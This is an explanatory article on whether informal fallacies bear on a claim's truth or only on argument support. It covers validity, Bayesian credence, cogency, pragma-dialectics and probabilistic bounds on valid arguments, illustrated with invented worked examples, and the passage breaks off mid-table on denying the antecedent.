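# Do informal fallacies bear on whether a claim is true, or only on whether an argument supports it?

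## Arguments, truth and degrees of belief

In philosophy and logic, a fallacy is a bad argument that looks better than it is. Logicians have named such arguments since Aristotle, and some of the names, such as ad hominem, slippery slope and begging the question, are now common in everyday arguments. People who use these names want to criticise someone's reasoning, and often to win the dispute as well. A good criticism of the reasoning may or may not settle the dispute, and working out when it does takes logic, probability theory and psychology.

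A friend with a cold takes zinc tablets, recovers within a week, and concludes that zinc shortens colds. Textbooks call this inference *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), since she treats one event as the cause of another only because it came first. Many colds end within a week anyway, but her conclusion may well be true. A listener who had no firm view has now heard one poor reason to believe that zinc shortens colds. Should he believe it a little more than before, exactly as much, or a little less?

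### Arguments and their faults

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The friend's argument has a single premise (she took zinc and was well within a week) and the conclusion that zinc shortens colds. A claim is a statement whose truth is in question, and it is usually the conclusion of some argument. A doctor, a salesman and a friend can each give a different argument for the same claim about zinc, but how well they argue does not affect whether the claim is true.

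The strictest test of an argument is validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. A merely valid argument can have a false conclusion, as in the stock example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, which is about time-travelling toasters. The table shows this argument alongside four others.

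| Argument | Valid? | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All humans are living beings; all living beings are mortal; so all humans are mortal. | Yes (and sound) | True | True |
| All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices. | Yes | False | False |
| All whales are fish; all fish are mammals; so all whales are mammals. | Yes | False | True |
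| All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball. | No | True | False |
| Some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; so no ducks are mammals. | No | True | True |

A valid argument can have any combination of true and false premises and conclusion except true premises with a false conclusion. The whale argument reaches a true conclusion from two false premises. The flaw in the duck argument, from Sanson's logic course *Philosophy 112*, is harder to see because its premises and conclusion are all true. If some ducks were birds and others were mammals, both premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. The premises therefore do not guarantee the conclusion, which is true, in Sanson's words, "only by accident".

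Validity is too high a standard for most everyday arguments. Someone who expects the sun to rise in the east tomorrow because it always has is relying on an invalid argument, since the sun could have risen there every day so far and still not do so tomorrow. Philosophers call such arguments inductive. They are meant only to make a conclusion more likely, and some do so much more than others. The friend's argument about zinc is inductive, and so is an argument from a clinical trial with ten thousand patients. Both are invalid, but they differ in how much their premises support their conclusions. Testing for validity cannot show this difference because an argument can only be valid or invalid.

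Logicians call a fallacy formal when the error is visible in the argument's logical form alone. With letters in place of its words, the basketball argument becomes "All A are F; x is F; so x is an A", which logicians call the undistributed middle. True premises in this pattern don't guarantee a true conclusion, whatever the letters stand for.

An informal fallacy depends on an argument's content, wording or context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of equivocation, the use of one phrase in two senses: death is the end of life, and the end of life (now meaning its purpose) is happiness, so to die is to be happy. It also gives an example of an ad hominem, an argument based on the person who holds a view. Someone dismisses Thompson's proposal for the wetlands because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. As the entry points out,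 her plan may still be very good.

Informal fallacies are often invalid, but not always. In the simplest form of begging the question, a premise restates the conclusion. The argument is valid, because the same statement cannot be both true and false, but it is useless to anyone who doubts the conclusion. *Rational argument, rational inference* (Hahn, Harris and Oaksford) accordingly treats fallaciousness and invalidity as separate properties. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument a fallacy, and some judge arguments by cogency, a looser standard than soundness that requires premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

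### Credence and Bayes's theorem

Zinc either shortens colds or it doesn't, but the listener doesn't know which, and he can be more or less confident that it does. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. If he is 80% confident that zinc shortens colds, his credence in that claim is 0.8.

Credences have to fit together: someone with a credence of 0.4 in a claim should have 0.6 in its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates one argument for this rule with bets. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false, and is willing to bet accordingly. He will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. He has then spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. (Some philosophers object that this is a practical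 reason for having tidy credences, when what they wanted was a reason connected with truth.)

Describing learning requires conditional probability, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. It equals the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E.

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates conditional probability with US deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January died that year, so the probability that a random member of the group died is 0.0087. About 16.6 million of them were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died, so the probability of death given that the person was at least 75 is 1.36/16.6, or 0.082.

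Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who model belief in this way, hold that when a person learns E and nothing else, their new credence in H should equal their earlier credence in H given E. Their credence in H before learning E is called the prior, and their credence afterwards is called the posterior.

Bayes's theorem gives a convenient way to get from one to the other. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. In this form the theorem is:

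P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence E is if the claim H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the rule. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

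To put invented figures on the zinc case, suppose the listener starts with a credence of 0.40 that zinc shortens colds, and believes his friend's report of her week. He thinks someone who takes zinc has a 90% chance of being well within a week if it works, and a 75% chance if it doesn't.

- Prior odds: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667, or 2 to 3.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2.
- Posterior odds: 0.667 × 1.2 = 0.8, or 4 to 5.
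- Posterior credence: 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44.

The recovery therefore raises his degree of belief from 0.40 to 0.44. The size of this increase depends on how the story reached him. If twenty of his friends had taken zinc and he had heard only from the one with the best story, the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1, because at least one of the twenty would be well within a week whether or not zinc worked.

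The result also depends on where he began. A more sceptical listener, with a prior of 0.05, would apply the same ratio of 1.2 and end at about 0.06. The two listeners would still disagree about zinc, even though they agree about the strength of the evidence. Bayesians disagree about whether either starting point is better. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior consistent with the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as giving equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish.

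### What a bad argument could change

A listener who decides that an argument is bad might revise any of three things: his view of how much the premises support the conclusion, his credence in the claim, and his opinion of the person arguing.

Support and credence can differ widely, though they are easy to confuse because strong support tends to produce high credence. In the mortality figures, learning that the random American was 75 or older should multiply the odds of death by about ten, from roughly 1 to 114 to roughly 1 to 11. That is strong support for the claim that the person died, yet the person most probably survived the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, the change that a new item makes, from total evidence, the balance of everything a person has to go on. The opposite mismatch is just as common. A doctor who knows the research on smoking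 and hears a patient argue that cigarettes are harmful because they smell bad will find no support in the argument but remain nearly certain of its conclusion.

The listener may decide that his friend is careless about causes and give less weight to her next recommendation, without changing his mind about zinc. Or he may decide that she was only making conversation. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that the reliability of whoever presents an argument seems to matter to its strength, and that traditional methods of evaluating arguments leave it out. The calculation above implicitly assumed that the friend was reliable, because the listener took her word that she had recovered within the week.

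### Three answers

One answer to the listener's question is that a fallacy has no bearing on truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one flawed argument for a conclusion does not justify rejecting it. Inferring that the conclusion is false is itself a mistake, called the argument from fallacy. In his blog post *Updating on Bad Arguments*, Guive considers and rejects a similar intuition about belief. On that intuition, people can offer bad arguments for anything, even the truth, so hearing one should leave the listener's degree of belief at 0.40.

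A second answer is that many so-called fallacies provide evidence, weak or strong, for their conclusions. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue that an argument's strength depends on its content, not its structure. The fact that nobody has disproved ghosts is hardly a reason to believe in them, but the lack of any loan record in a library's catalogue is a good reason to expect the book on the shelf. On this view, the listener can reasonably move to a degree of belief of 0.44.

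Guive defends the third answer, that a bad argument can be evidence against its own conclusion. Suppose the friend is a pharmacist, and the listener expected her to cite clinical trials if there were any worth citing. Her recovery may count slightly in favour of zinc, but her having nothing better to offer counts against it. If he had expected enough from her, his degree of belief should end up below 0.40.

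## What a charge of fallacy says about an argument

Suppose the listener asks his friend why she thinks zinc shortens colds, and she replies, "I don't have to justify that to you." Argumentation theorists call this evading the burden of proof. Some of them consider it always a fallacy, and others think it depends on the occasion. On a common textbook definition, it cannot be a fallacy, because she has not given an argument. These theorists mean different things by "fallacy", and only some of those meanings bear on how confident the listener should be that zinc shortens colds.

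### False beliefs and deceptive arguments

Outside philosophy, people often use "fallacy" for a common false belief, as in "it's a fallacy that we use only ten per cent of our brains". Some philosophers have also used the word for beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill counted belief in ghosts as a fallacy. In this sense a fallacy is false by definition, so anyone who accepts the charge should have a very low credence in the claim. The charge doesn't concern arguments, so if zinc does not shorten colds, the popular belief that it does is a fallacy however well someone argues for it. The friend's refusal to give reasons is not a fallacy in this sense, because a refusal is not a belief. Most academic writers on fallacies avoid this usage, but it may help explain why "that's a fallacy" so often sounds like a refutation.

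In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle treats fallacies as arguments that only appear to refute a thesis. He is discussing debates in which one person defends a thesis and another asks questions, hoping to deduce its opposite from the answers. In a passage quoted in *Committing Fallacies and the Appearance Condition* (Hansen, 2023), he compares fallacies to people who look fit because of how they dress, and to cheap metals that look like silver or gold. A fallacious refutation leaves the thesis unrefuted but does not make it true. Even a genuine refutation shows only that the thesis conflicts with the defender's other answers, and the defender could keep the thesis by taking back one of those.

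The modern debate starts with Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970), which attacked what he called the "standard treatment" in textbooks. He reported that it defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, though Hansen has since disputed that this definition was so widely accepted. Even the best inductive arguments are invalid, so a charge of fallacy in this sense is compatible with a credence of 0.1 or 0.99 in the conclusion.

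The philosopher Gerald Massey objected in 1981 that this charge is also hard to prove. A critic can't just point out that an argument has an invalid form, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. For example, any valid argument with a single premise has the invalid form "P, so Q". In Massey's view, the only systematic way to show that an argument is invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false. A critic who can do that doesn't need the charge of fallacy to know that the conclusion is false.

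Hansen keeps the idea that fallacies seem better than they are, but drops validity as the test. He defines a fallacy as any move in an argument that seems to meet a standard of good reasoning but falls short of it, whichever standard one prefers. He takes no side on whether the misleading appearance is essential. Ralph Johnson, a founder of informal logic, left appearance out of his definition because an argument that fools one person may not fool another. He required instead that the mistake be common.

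Hansen argues that if appearance does matter, a person commits a fallacy by mistaking a bad argument for a good one. A salesman who uses one customer's recovery to sell zinc, knowing that it proves little, causes other people to commit a fallacy without committing it himself. The charge is then partly about a person's thinking, but the mistake is about the argument, and the person making it might have believed the conclusion for years on better grounds. Hansen includes moves other than arguments, so the friend's refusal could count as a fallacy here, but only if it looks like a proper reply to someone.

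### Breaking the rules of a discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the Dutch founders of pragma-dialectics, start their theory from disagreements between people. In their ideal "critical discussion," two parties identify what they disagree about, agree on starting points, exchange arguments and criticisms, and then decide whose position has withstood the criticism. The discussion has ten rules, and breaking any of them is a fallacy. Threatening an opponent is a fallacy because it stops her from speaking freely. Using ambiguous language is also a fallacy, because the parties may end up agreeing to different things.

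One of the rules is that people must defend their claims when asked. *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) compares how several theories handle evading the burden of proof, and points out that in pragma-dialectics it is always a fallacy, because it hinders resolving the disagreement. But the listener has learned nothing about zinc from his friend's breaking a rule. Unless he takes her silence as evidence, his credence should stay at 0.40.

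Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, thought a single set of rules was too rigid. People argue to persuade, inquire or negotiate, and he defined a fallacy as a technique that would be legitimate in one kind of dialogue but hinders the purpose of the dialogue in which it is used. Hinton and Wagemans explain that, on Walton's theory, evading the burden of proof is a fallacy in a scientific discussion but may be reasonable in some legal settings. A scientist is expected to support her results, for example, but a defendant in a criminal trial can decline to prove her innocence.

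Whether a threat is judged a fallacy can depend on more than whether it provides evidence. A union that threatens to strike is negotiating normally, and its threat gives the employer a reason to raise wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts threats like this with the argument that you should believe a candidate is the best one for office because you will be evicted otherwise. Neither threat is evidence for anything the two sides might disagree about. But nobody in the wage negotiation was asking for evidence, so the union's threat is not a fallacy on Walton's definition.

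### Failing to justify a belief

John Biro and Harvey Siegel think that arguments have one central purpose, which is to take people from what they already know or justifiably believe to something they do not. An argument that cannot do this is a fallacy. Biro's example is about a committee:

- Everyone on the committee went to Eton.
- Fortesque is on the committee.
- So Fortesque went to Eton.

The argument is valid. But if the only way to establish the first premise is to check where each member went to school, then nobody can know it without already knowing where Fortesque went, and the argument begs the question. If the committee has a by-law that admits only people who went to Eton, the same three sentences make a good argument.

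A charge of fallacy in this sense does concern belief. Someone whose only reason for thinking that Fortesque went to Eton is the question-begging argument has no justification for thinking so, and should stop relying on that argument. The conclusion might still be true. A good argument doesn't guarantee a true conclusion either, as Siegel and Biro acknowledge in *The pragma-dialectician’s dilemma* (2010), because people are sometimes justified in believing a falsehood. Christoph Lumer, who defends a similar theory, argues that justification has to be the test because theories that judge arguments by whether they persuade endorse many that lead to false beliefs and then to bad decisions. On this approach, the friend who evades the burden of proof commits a fallacy because she fails to pass on whatever knowledge she has.

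The Bayesian definition is closest to the listener's own question. Kevin Korb and, separately, Hahn and Oaksford treat a fallacy as an argument that turns out to be weak when one works through the probabilities. In *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, Korb (2004) finds more merit in the traditional fallacies than people generally acknowledge, and Hahn and Oaksford reach similar conclusions about several of them. On this view, the friend's refusal is not a weak argument, because it has no premise and so gives the listener no evidence whose probability they could compare if zinc works and if it doesn't.

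"Weak" is ambiguous, though, because support and credence can differ, as they did in the mortality figures. A weak argument could be one that leaves its conclusion improbable or one that barely changes the conclusion's probability. Hahn and Oaksford call the amount of change an argument's "force". The distinction affects what a charge of fallacy implies, and it is easiest to see with a more detailed account of what makes an argument good.

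### Cogency in terms of probability

*Logical Self-Defense* (1977), a textbook by Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, replaced soundness with cogency as the standard for everyday arguments. They held that whether a premise is acceptable depends on the audience, and they defined a fallacy as an argument that fails the test of acceptability, relevance or sufficiency in a common way. This makes a charge of fallacy more informative, because it identifies the test that the argument fails. "Irrelevant reason" means that the premises give no support, while "hasty conclusion" means that they may give some, but too little.

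Johnson and Blair left relevance and sufficiency undefined and explained them with examples. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, supply definitions. Writing C for the claim and R for the reason, meaning all the premises together, they call a reason relevant if it raises the probability of the claim:

P(C | R) > P(C)

Someone would be giving an irrelevant reason if they cited a coin landing heads as evidence that it landed at an even-numbered hundredth of a second. Heads is equally likely whether the number was even or odd, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the claim does not change.

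Sufficiency requires a threshold *t*, a probability at which the claim becomes acceptable. The right threshold depends on the situation. It might be just over 0.5 in a casual conversation and much higher in a criminal trial, and it could be below 0.5 if ignoring an unlikely danger would be disastrous. A reason is sufficient if it takes the claim from below the threshold to the threshold or beyond:

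P(C | R) ≥ *t* > P(C)

Any reason that passes this test also raises the probability of the claim, so a sufficient reason is always relevant. Informal logicians had usually listed sufficiency and relevance as separate requirements.

In an invented example, one person in a hundred in a population has coeliac disease. A blood test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. A woman from this population tests positive, and her brother concludes that she has the disease.

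- Prior odds: 1 to 99.
- Posterior odds: 18 to 99.
- Posterior credence: 18/117, or about 0.15.

If the threshold is 0.5, her brother's argument does not meet the standard of sufficiency, and a critic who calls it a hasty conclusion is right. But the test result has made the disease about fifteen times as probable as before, which gives her doctor an excellent reason to order a biopsy. If her brother dropped his argument and went back to a credence of 0.01, he would be making a worse mistake than the one the critic accused him of.

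Suppose the biopsy has confirmed the disease and everyone's credence is 0.98. An aunt says that of course the woman has coeliac disease, because she is a Scorpio. People with and without the disease are equally likely to be Scorpios, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.98. The probability of the claim given the aunt's reason is far above the threshold, but her reason did not raise it, so her argument gives no support to a conclusion that is almost certainly true.

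Godden and Zenker require the prior to be below the threshold because they want to know whether this particular reason makes the claim acceptable. The requirement has an awkward side effect. The table shows what the same positive blood test does for people who start with different probabilities of disease, assuming the test is equally reliable for all of them.

| Prior credence | Likelihood ratio | Posterior credence | Increase | Sufficient at a threshold of 0.5? |
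| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | No, still below it |
| 0.30 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 18 | 0.999 | 0.02 | No, already above it |

In the last row, a good test reduces the chance of error from 1 in 50 to roughly 1 in 900, but it does not count as a sufficient reason. It would be odd to tell the doctor that her argument is defective because she already had a biopsy. It seems better to say that sufficiency depends on what the audience believed before hearing the argument, and that an argument can be insufficient without being faulty.

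The table also shows why it matters how force is measured. Godden and Zenker measure it as the posterior minus the prior, so the same test result has a force of 0.14, 0.59 or 0.02 depending on the hearer's prior. Hahn and Oaksford mention another measure, the likelihood ratio, which is 18 in every row. The likelihood ratio is more useful for comparing pieces of evidence, while the difference is more useful for working out how much an audience should change its mind. On either measure, a premise that merely restates the conclusion has no force, which is why a question-begging argument is useless even though it is valid.

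### Weak reasons and doubtful premises

Some informal logicians hold that an audience should not draw any inference from an argument that fails the tests of cogency. Godden and Zenker argue that this rule leads to errors, and give an example in which someone hears four reasons for a claim, one after another. The claim starts with a probability of 0.17. Each reason has a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.15 if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.67.

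None of the four arguments alone could raise the claim's probability from 0.17 to above 0.5. But if the person updates on each in turn, the probability rises to about 0.25, 0.36, 0.49 and finally 0.61. Someone who dismissed each argument as insufficient would stay at 0.17, even though the four together make the claim more likely than not.

An informal logician could reply that the four reasons should be judged together. Godden and Zenker answer that, with probabilities, each reason can make its small contribution when it arrives, so there is no need to remember them all until they add up to something. The calculation assumes that the reasons are independent in the sense that, if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one reason would not make the others more or less likely. Four newspaper articles that all rely on the same anonymous source would not meet this condition, so their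 contributions could not be combined in this way.

Doubtful premises raise a similar problem. Johnson recommends removing unacceptable premises before asking whether the rest are sufficient. But people can be partly confident in a premise, and in that case it should have part of its effect. The rule for this, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is an average of what one would believe if the premise were true and what one would believe if it were false, weighted by one's new confidence in the premise:

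New P(C) = P(C | R) × new P(R) + P(C | not-R) × new P(not-R)

In another invented case, a man thinks there is a 0.30 chance his neighbours are away. He knows their drive is empty 90% of the time when they are away and 20% of the time when they are at home. If he were certain the drive was empty, his credence that they were away would rise to 0.66, and if he were certain it wasn't, his credence would fall to 0.05. He looks out on a foggy evening and is 70% sure the drive is empty. His new credence should be 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.48. If he accepted only premises he was at least 85% sure of, he would ignore what he saw and stay at 0.30.

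### Rules or probabilities

These criticisms assume that probability is the right standard for arguments. The psychologists Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn noticed that researchers in their field constantly compare people's reasoning with norms but seldom ask what makes something a norm. In *Normative theories of argumentation* (2012), they conclude that norms for rational argument are both possible and desirable, and that the Bayesian approach offers solid ones. They see the main question as how much new evidence should change existing beliefs, which a rule such as "defend your claim when asked" does not answer.

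Hahn and Oaksford suggest that theorists settled for consensus as the aim of argument because a standard for judging the content of arguments seemed unattainable. They think probability provides one. People with different priors can agree about the strength of an argument, as the two listeners did about zinc, and enough shared evidence will bring their credences together unless one of them started at exactly 0 or 1.

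Walton and others object that people rarely have exact numbers to put into the calculation. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough numbers are often enough, perhaps chosen from a five-value scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and that one can check whether changing them changes the answer. In the coeliac example, a positive test leaves the probability of disease below 0.5 for any prior below about 0.05, so the brother's critic does not need to know exactly how common the disease is.

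Choosing a starting probability is more of a problem. Imagine an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where half of the coloured balls are red and half are blue. Someone who knows nothing else might give white a probability of 1/2, since a ball is either white or coloured, or 1/3, since it is white, red or blue. Hahn and Oaksford accept that no neutral choice exists, but add that the choice matters less as people draw more balls. This helps little in an everyday dispute where no more evidence will arrive. The Bayesian standard therefore gives firmer guidance about how much an argument should change someone's confidence in a claim than about how confident they should end up, although people can disagree about likelihoods as well.

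Another of Walton's objections involves a small man who accuses a large man of assault. The small man says he would hardly have attacked someone so much stronger. The large man can answer that he would hardly have attacked someone so much weaker, knowing that everybody would suspect him. Both stories seem plausible, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so they can't both be high. Distinguishing force from credence removes much of the difficulty. Each argument can have considerable force in its own direction, and a juror who has heard both still ends up with a single credence.

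Defenders of pragma-dialectics deny that a standard for arguments must be about evidence. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, quoted in Siegel and Biro's *Rationality, Reasonableness, and Critical Rationalism*, judge a procedure by whether it helps to resolve differences of opinion and whether the people involved accept it. Their colleagues Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar add that the rules should be judged by how well they promote criticism rather than by their "epistemic worth".

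Siegel and Biro regard this as a concession. If the parties choose their own starting points, they can follow every rule and reach a conclusion that nobody should believe. Two astrologers, for example, could have an exemplary critical discussion about whether Mercury's position makes this a bad week to sign a contract, but their agreement would be only as good as the assumptions they share. David Botting has defended pragma-dialectics by arguing that positions that everyone in a dispute accepts will generally be epistemically good too. Lumer (2012) rejects his arguments in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*.

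Garssen has since defended pragma-dialectics, and Siegel (2024) has replied. Siegel stresses that "argument" can mean a set of propositions, something a speaker does, or an exchange between people. Much of the conflict therefore looks avoidable, since an exchange can break a rule while the propositions still support each other. Hahn and Oaksford themselves think that rules of discussion would still be necessary if everyone accepted the Bayesian standard. If one side silences the other, the audience might never hear the strongest argument. Like the listener who hears only the best of twenty stories about zinc, the audience should then be less confident.

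### Describing an argument before judging it

People who agree on a standard can also misunderstand each other, because the names of fallacies both describe and condemn. Some writers use "slippery slope" for a kind of argument that may be good or bad, while others use it only for a mistake. Hinton and Wagemans blame this mixture of description and judgment for the problems that Boudry and colleagues find in lists of fallacies. They think it encourages critics to choose a label because they already dislike the argument. People then tend to dismiss the labelled argument entirely, when the fault may only have weakened it.

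Their solution is to describe an argument first and judge it separately afterwards. One of their examples is "This book is great because it was written by Javier Marías." The analyst first notes that the argument draws a value judgement from a fact about the same book, and that it relies on an unstated link between being written by Marías and being great. The analyst then asks whether the argument is on topic, whether Marías wrote the book, whether his having written it gives enough support to the conclusion, and whether "great" means enjoyable or important to literature. A fallacy is a failure on one of these questions and is named after the fault, so a false premise is a "Premise fallacy" and vague wording is a "Clarity fallacy".

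Hinton and Wagemans apply the word "fallacy" only to arguments, so they would not use it for the friend's refusal to justify herself. They also say that a verdict on one argument does not settle the wider disagreement, because other premises may support or undermine the same conclusion. Their procedure leaves a good deal to judgement, since the analyst must decide how strong the link between premise and conclusion needs to be, and the questions provide no way to measure it.

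But the procedure does show where a measurement would be useful. Calling the friend's original argument *post hoc ergo propter hoc* gives it a label, while a critic who follows Hinton and Wagemans would identify the weak part. The critic would accept her premise, since she did recover within a week, but object to the link, since most people recover within a week anyway. In the earlier calculation, that objection corresponds to the 75% chance of recovering if zinc doesn't work. If someone thought that chance was only 30%, the likelihood ratio would be 3 instead of 1.2, and the argument would raise a credence of 0.40 to 0.67.

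## What valid form does and does not do for probability

The friend with the cold could make her argument valid by adding a premise: whenever someone takes a remedy and is well within a week, the remedy works. Since she took zinc and was well within a week, it follows that zinc works. This should not persuade her listener any more than before, because his objection to the inference is now an objection to the new premise. People are rarely certain of their premises, so how much validity helps the listener depends on how much of his doubt about the premises carries over to the conclusion.

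### Adding up the uncertainties

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied this question in the 1960s and 1970s. He called the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, so a premise with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot be greater than the uncertainties of the premises added together:

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

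According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes was the first to prove, in 1966, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most this sum, since the sum double-counts cases in which two premises are both false.

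Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the result with two broken matches lying lengthwise in a matchbox, one 0.9 and the other 0.8 as long as the box. Together they measure 1.7 box lengths, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if one premise has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7, and so is the probability of anything they entail.

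Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95. Their 0.05 chances of being false add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.5. The worst case arises when no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, some failures coincide, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they all come from one witness who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, that probability is 0.95.

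Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that independence is itself an inductive assumption, so anyone who relies on the figure of 0.60 is relying on more than logic. They also show that the worst case is always possible if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. A lottery is the standard example. With a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 won't win", "ticket 2 won't win" and so on are each almost certain. Together they entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false, so the conclusion's uncertainty is 1, exactly the sum of the premises' tiny uncertainties.

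Long arguments are safer when they have more premises than the conclusion needs. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people report that they are Democrats. The reports entail that exactly 629 are Democrats, but it would be rash to believe this, because a single mistake could make it false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. "At least 600" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong, and the average number of wrong reports is about 6.3. With that average, the chance of 30 or more errors is at most 21%, whether or not the errors are independent, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79.

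Only valid arguments come with this kind of guarantee. In one of Edgington's examples, someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three are playing tennis, the same person can be 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, and still consistently think that Mary has no chance against Sue, because Mary may be unable to cope with Sue's style of play.

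### When a premise is doubtful

Adams's result gives a minimum for the conclusion's probability, and the actual probability may be far higher. The argument about whales and fish has two false premises, so the minimum is zero, but its conclusion, that whales are mammals, is certainly true. A conclusion can therefore be less doubtful than the premises someone gives for it.

Jeffrey's rule, which handled the half-seen drive on the foggy evening, shows why. In a valid argument, the probability of the conclusion given the premises is 1, so the rule becomes:

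New P(C) = new P(R) + P(C | not-R) × new P(not-R)

Suppose a woman knows that engineering works always make her train late, and she is 60% sure that there are works today. Without works, the train is late half the time. Her credence that it will be late should be 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.80. A colleague then tells her that the works probably finished yesterday, and her confidence in them drops to 0.2. Her credence that the train will be late should fall to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.60. She has lost two thirds of her confidence in the premise but only a quarter of her confidence in the conclusion. (The calculation assumes that the colleague's news tells her nothing else about the train.)

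The conclusion would be exactly as doubtful as the premise only if the train were never late without engineering works. The woman does not mention how likely the conclusion is if the premise is false, and the validity of her argument does not determine it.

Jeffrey's rule also shows that an argument's validity doesn't guarantee its success. In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) treat hearing an argument as learning its premises. The argument's success then depends on its logical form, the evidence for the premises and what the hearer believed beforehand. If the hearer becomes no more confident in the premises, as may happen with a circular argument, even a valid argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

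### Affirming the consequent

The best-known formal fallacy has the form "If A, then C; C; so A." The "if" part of a conditional is its antecedent and the "then" part is its consequent, so logicians call this affirming the consequent. In Aristotle's example, the ground is wet after rain, so people suppose that if the ground is wet, it has been raining. The argument is invalid because a burst pipe could have wet the ground.

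An invalid argument can still be a good one. Suppose the probability of rain last night was 20%, rain always wets the street, and the street is wet on 10% of nights without rain. A man looks out in the morning and sees a wet street.

- Prior odds of rain: 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4.
- Likelihood ratio: 1 / 0.10 = 10.
- Posterior odds: 10 to 4.
- Posterior credence: 10/14, or about 0.71.

An invalid argument has made rain probable, when before it was unlikely. But if the council washes the street on most nights, so that it is wet on 80% of nights without rain, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and his credence in rain rises only to 0.24. The argument has the same form and the same true premises in both cases.

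Much scientific reasoning looks like this. A hypothesis predicts a result, experimenters observe it, and they become more confident in the hypothesis. Trpin (2024), in *Affirming the explanandum*, notes that inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence has a similar structure to affirming the consequent, and uses Bayesian reasoning to evaluate when such inferences are justified. As the wet street example shows, this evaluation depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with and how often the same evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were false.

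The example also shows that a valid form lets the man argue from rain to a wet street without knowing anything about street-washing. Suppose he has not looked outside, but a neighbour's report makes him 90% sure that it rained. He can then be at least 90% sure that the street is wet, whatever the council does. If the report instead makes him 90% sure that the street is wet, his credence in rain should depend on how often the street is wet without rain. It should be 0.64 if the street is rarely wet without rain and 0.21 if it is usually wet even then.

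### Denying the antecedent

A related fallacy has the form "If A, then C; not A; so not C." For example, someone learns that it did not rain and concludes that the street is dry. The table uses the same invented prior of 0.2 for rain and varies how often the street is wet when it has not rained.

| Wet without rain | Rain, given a wet street | Dry street, before any news | Dry street, given no rain |
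| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
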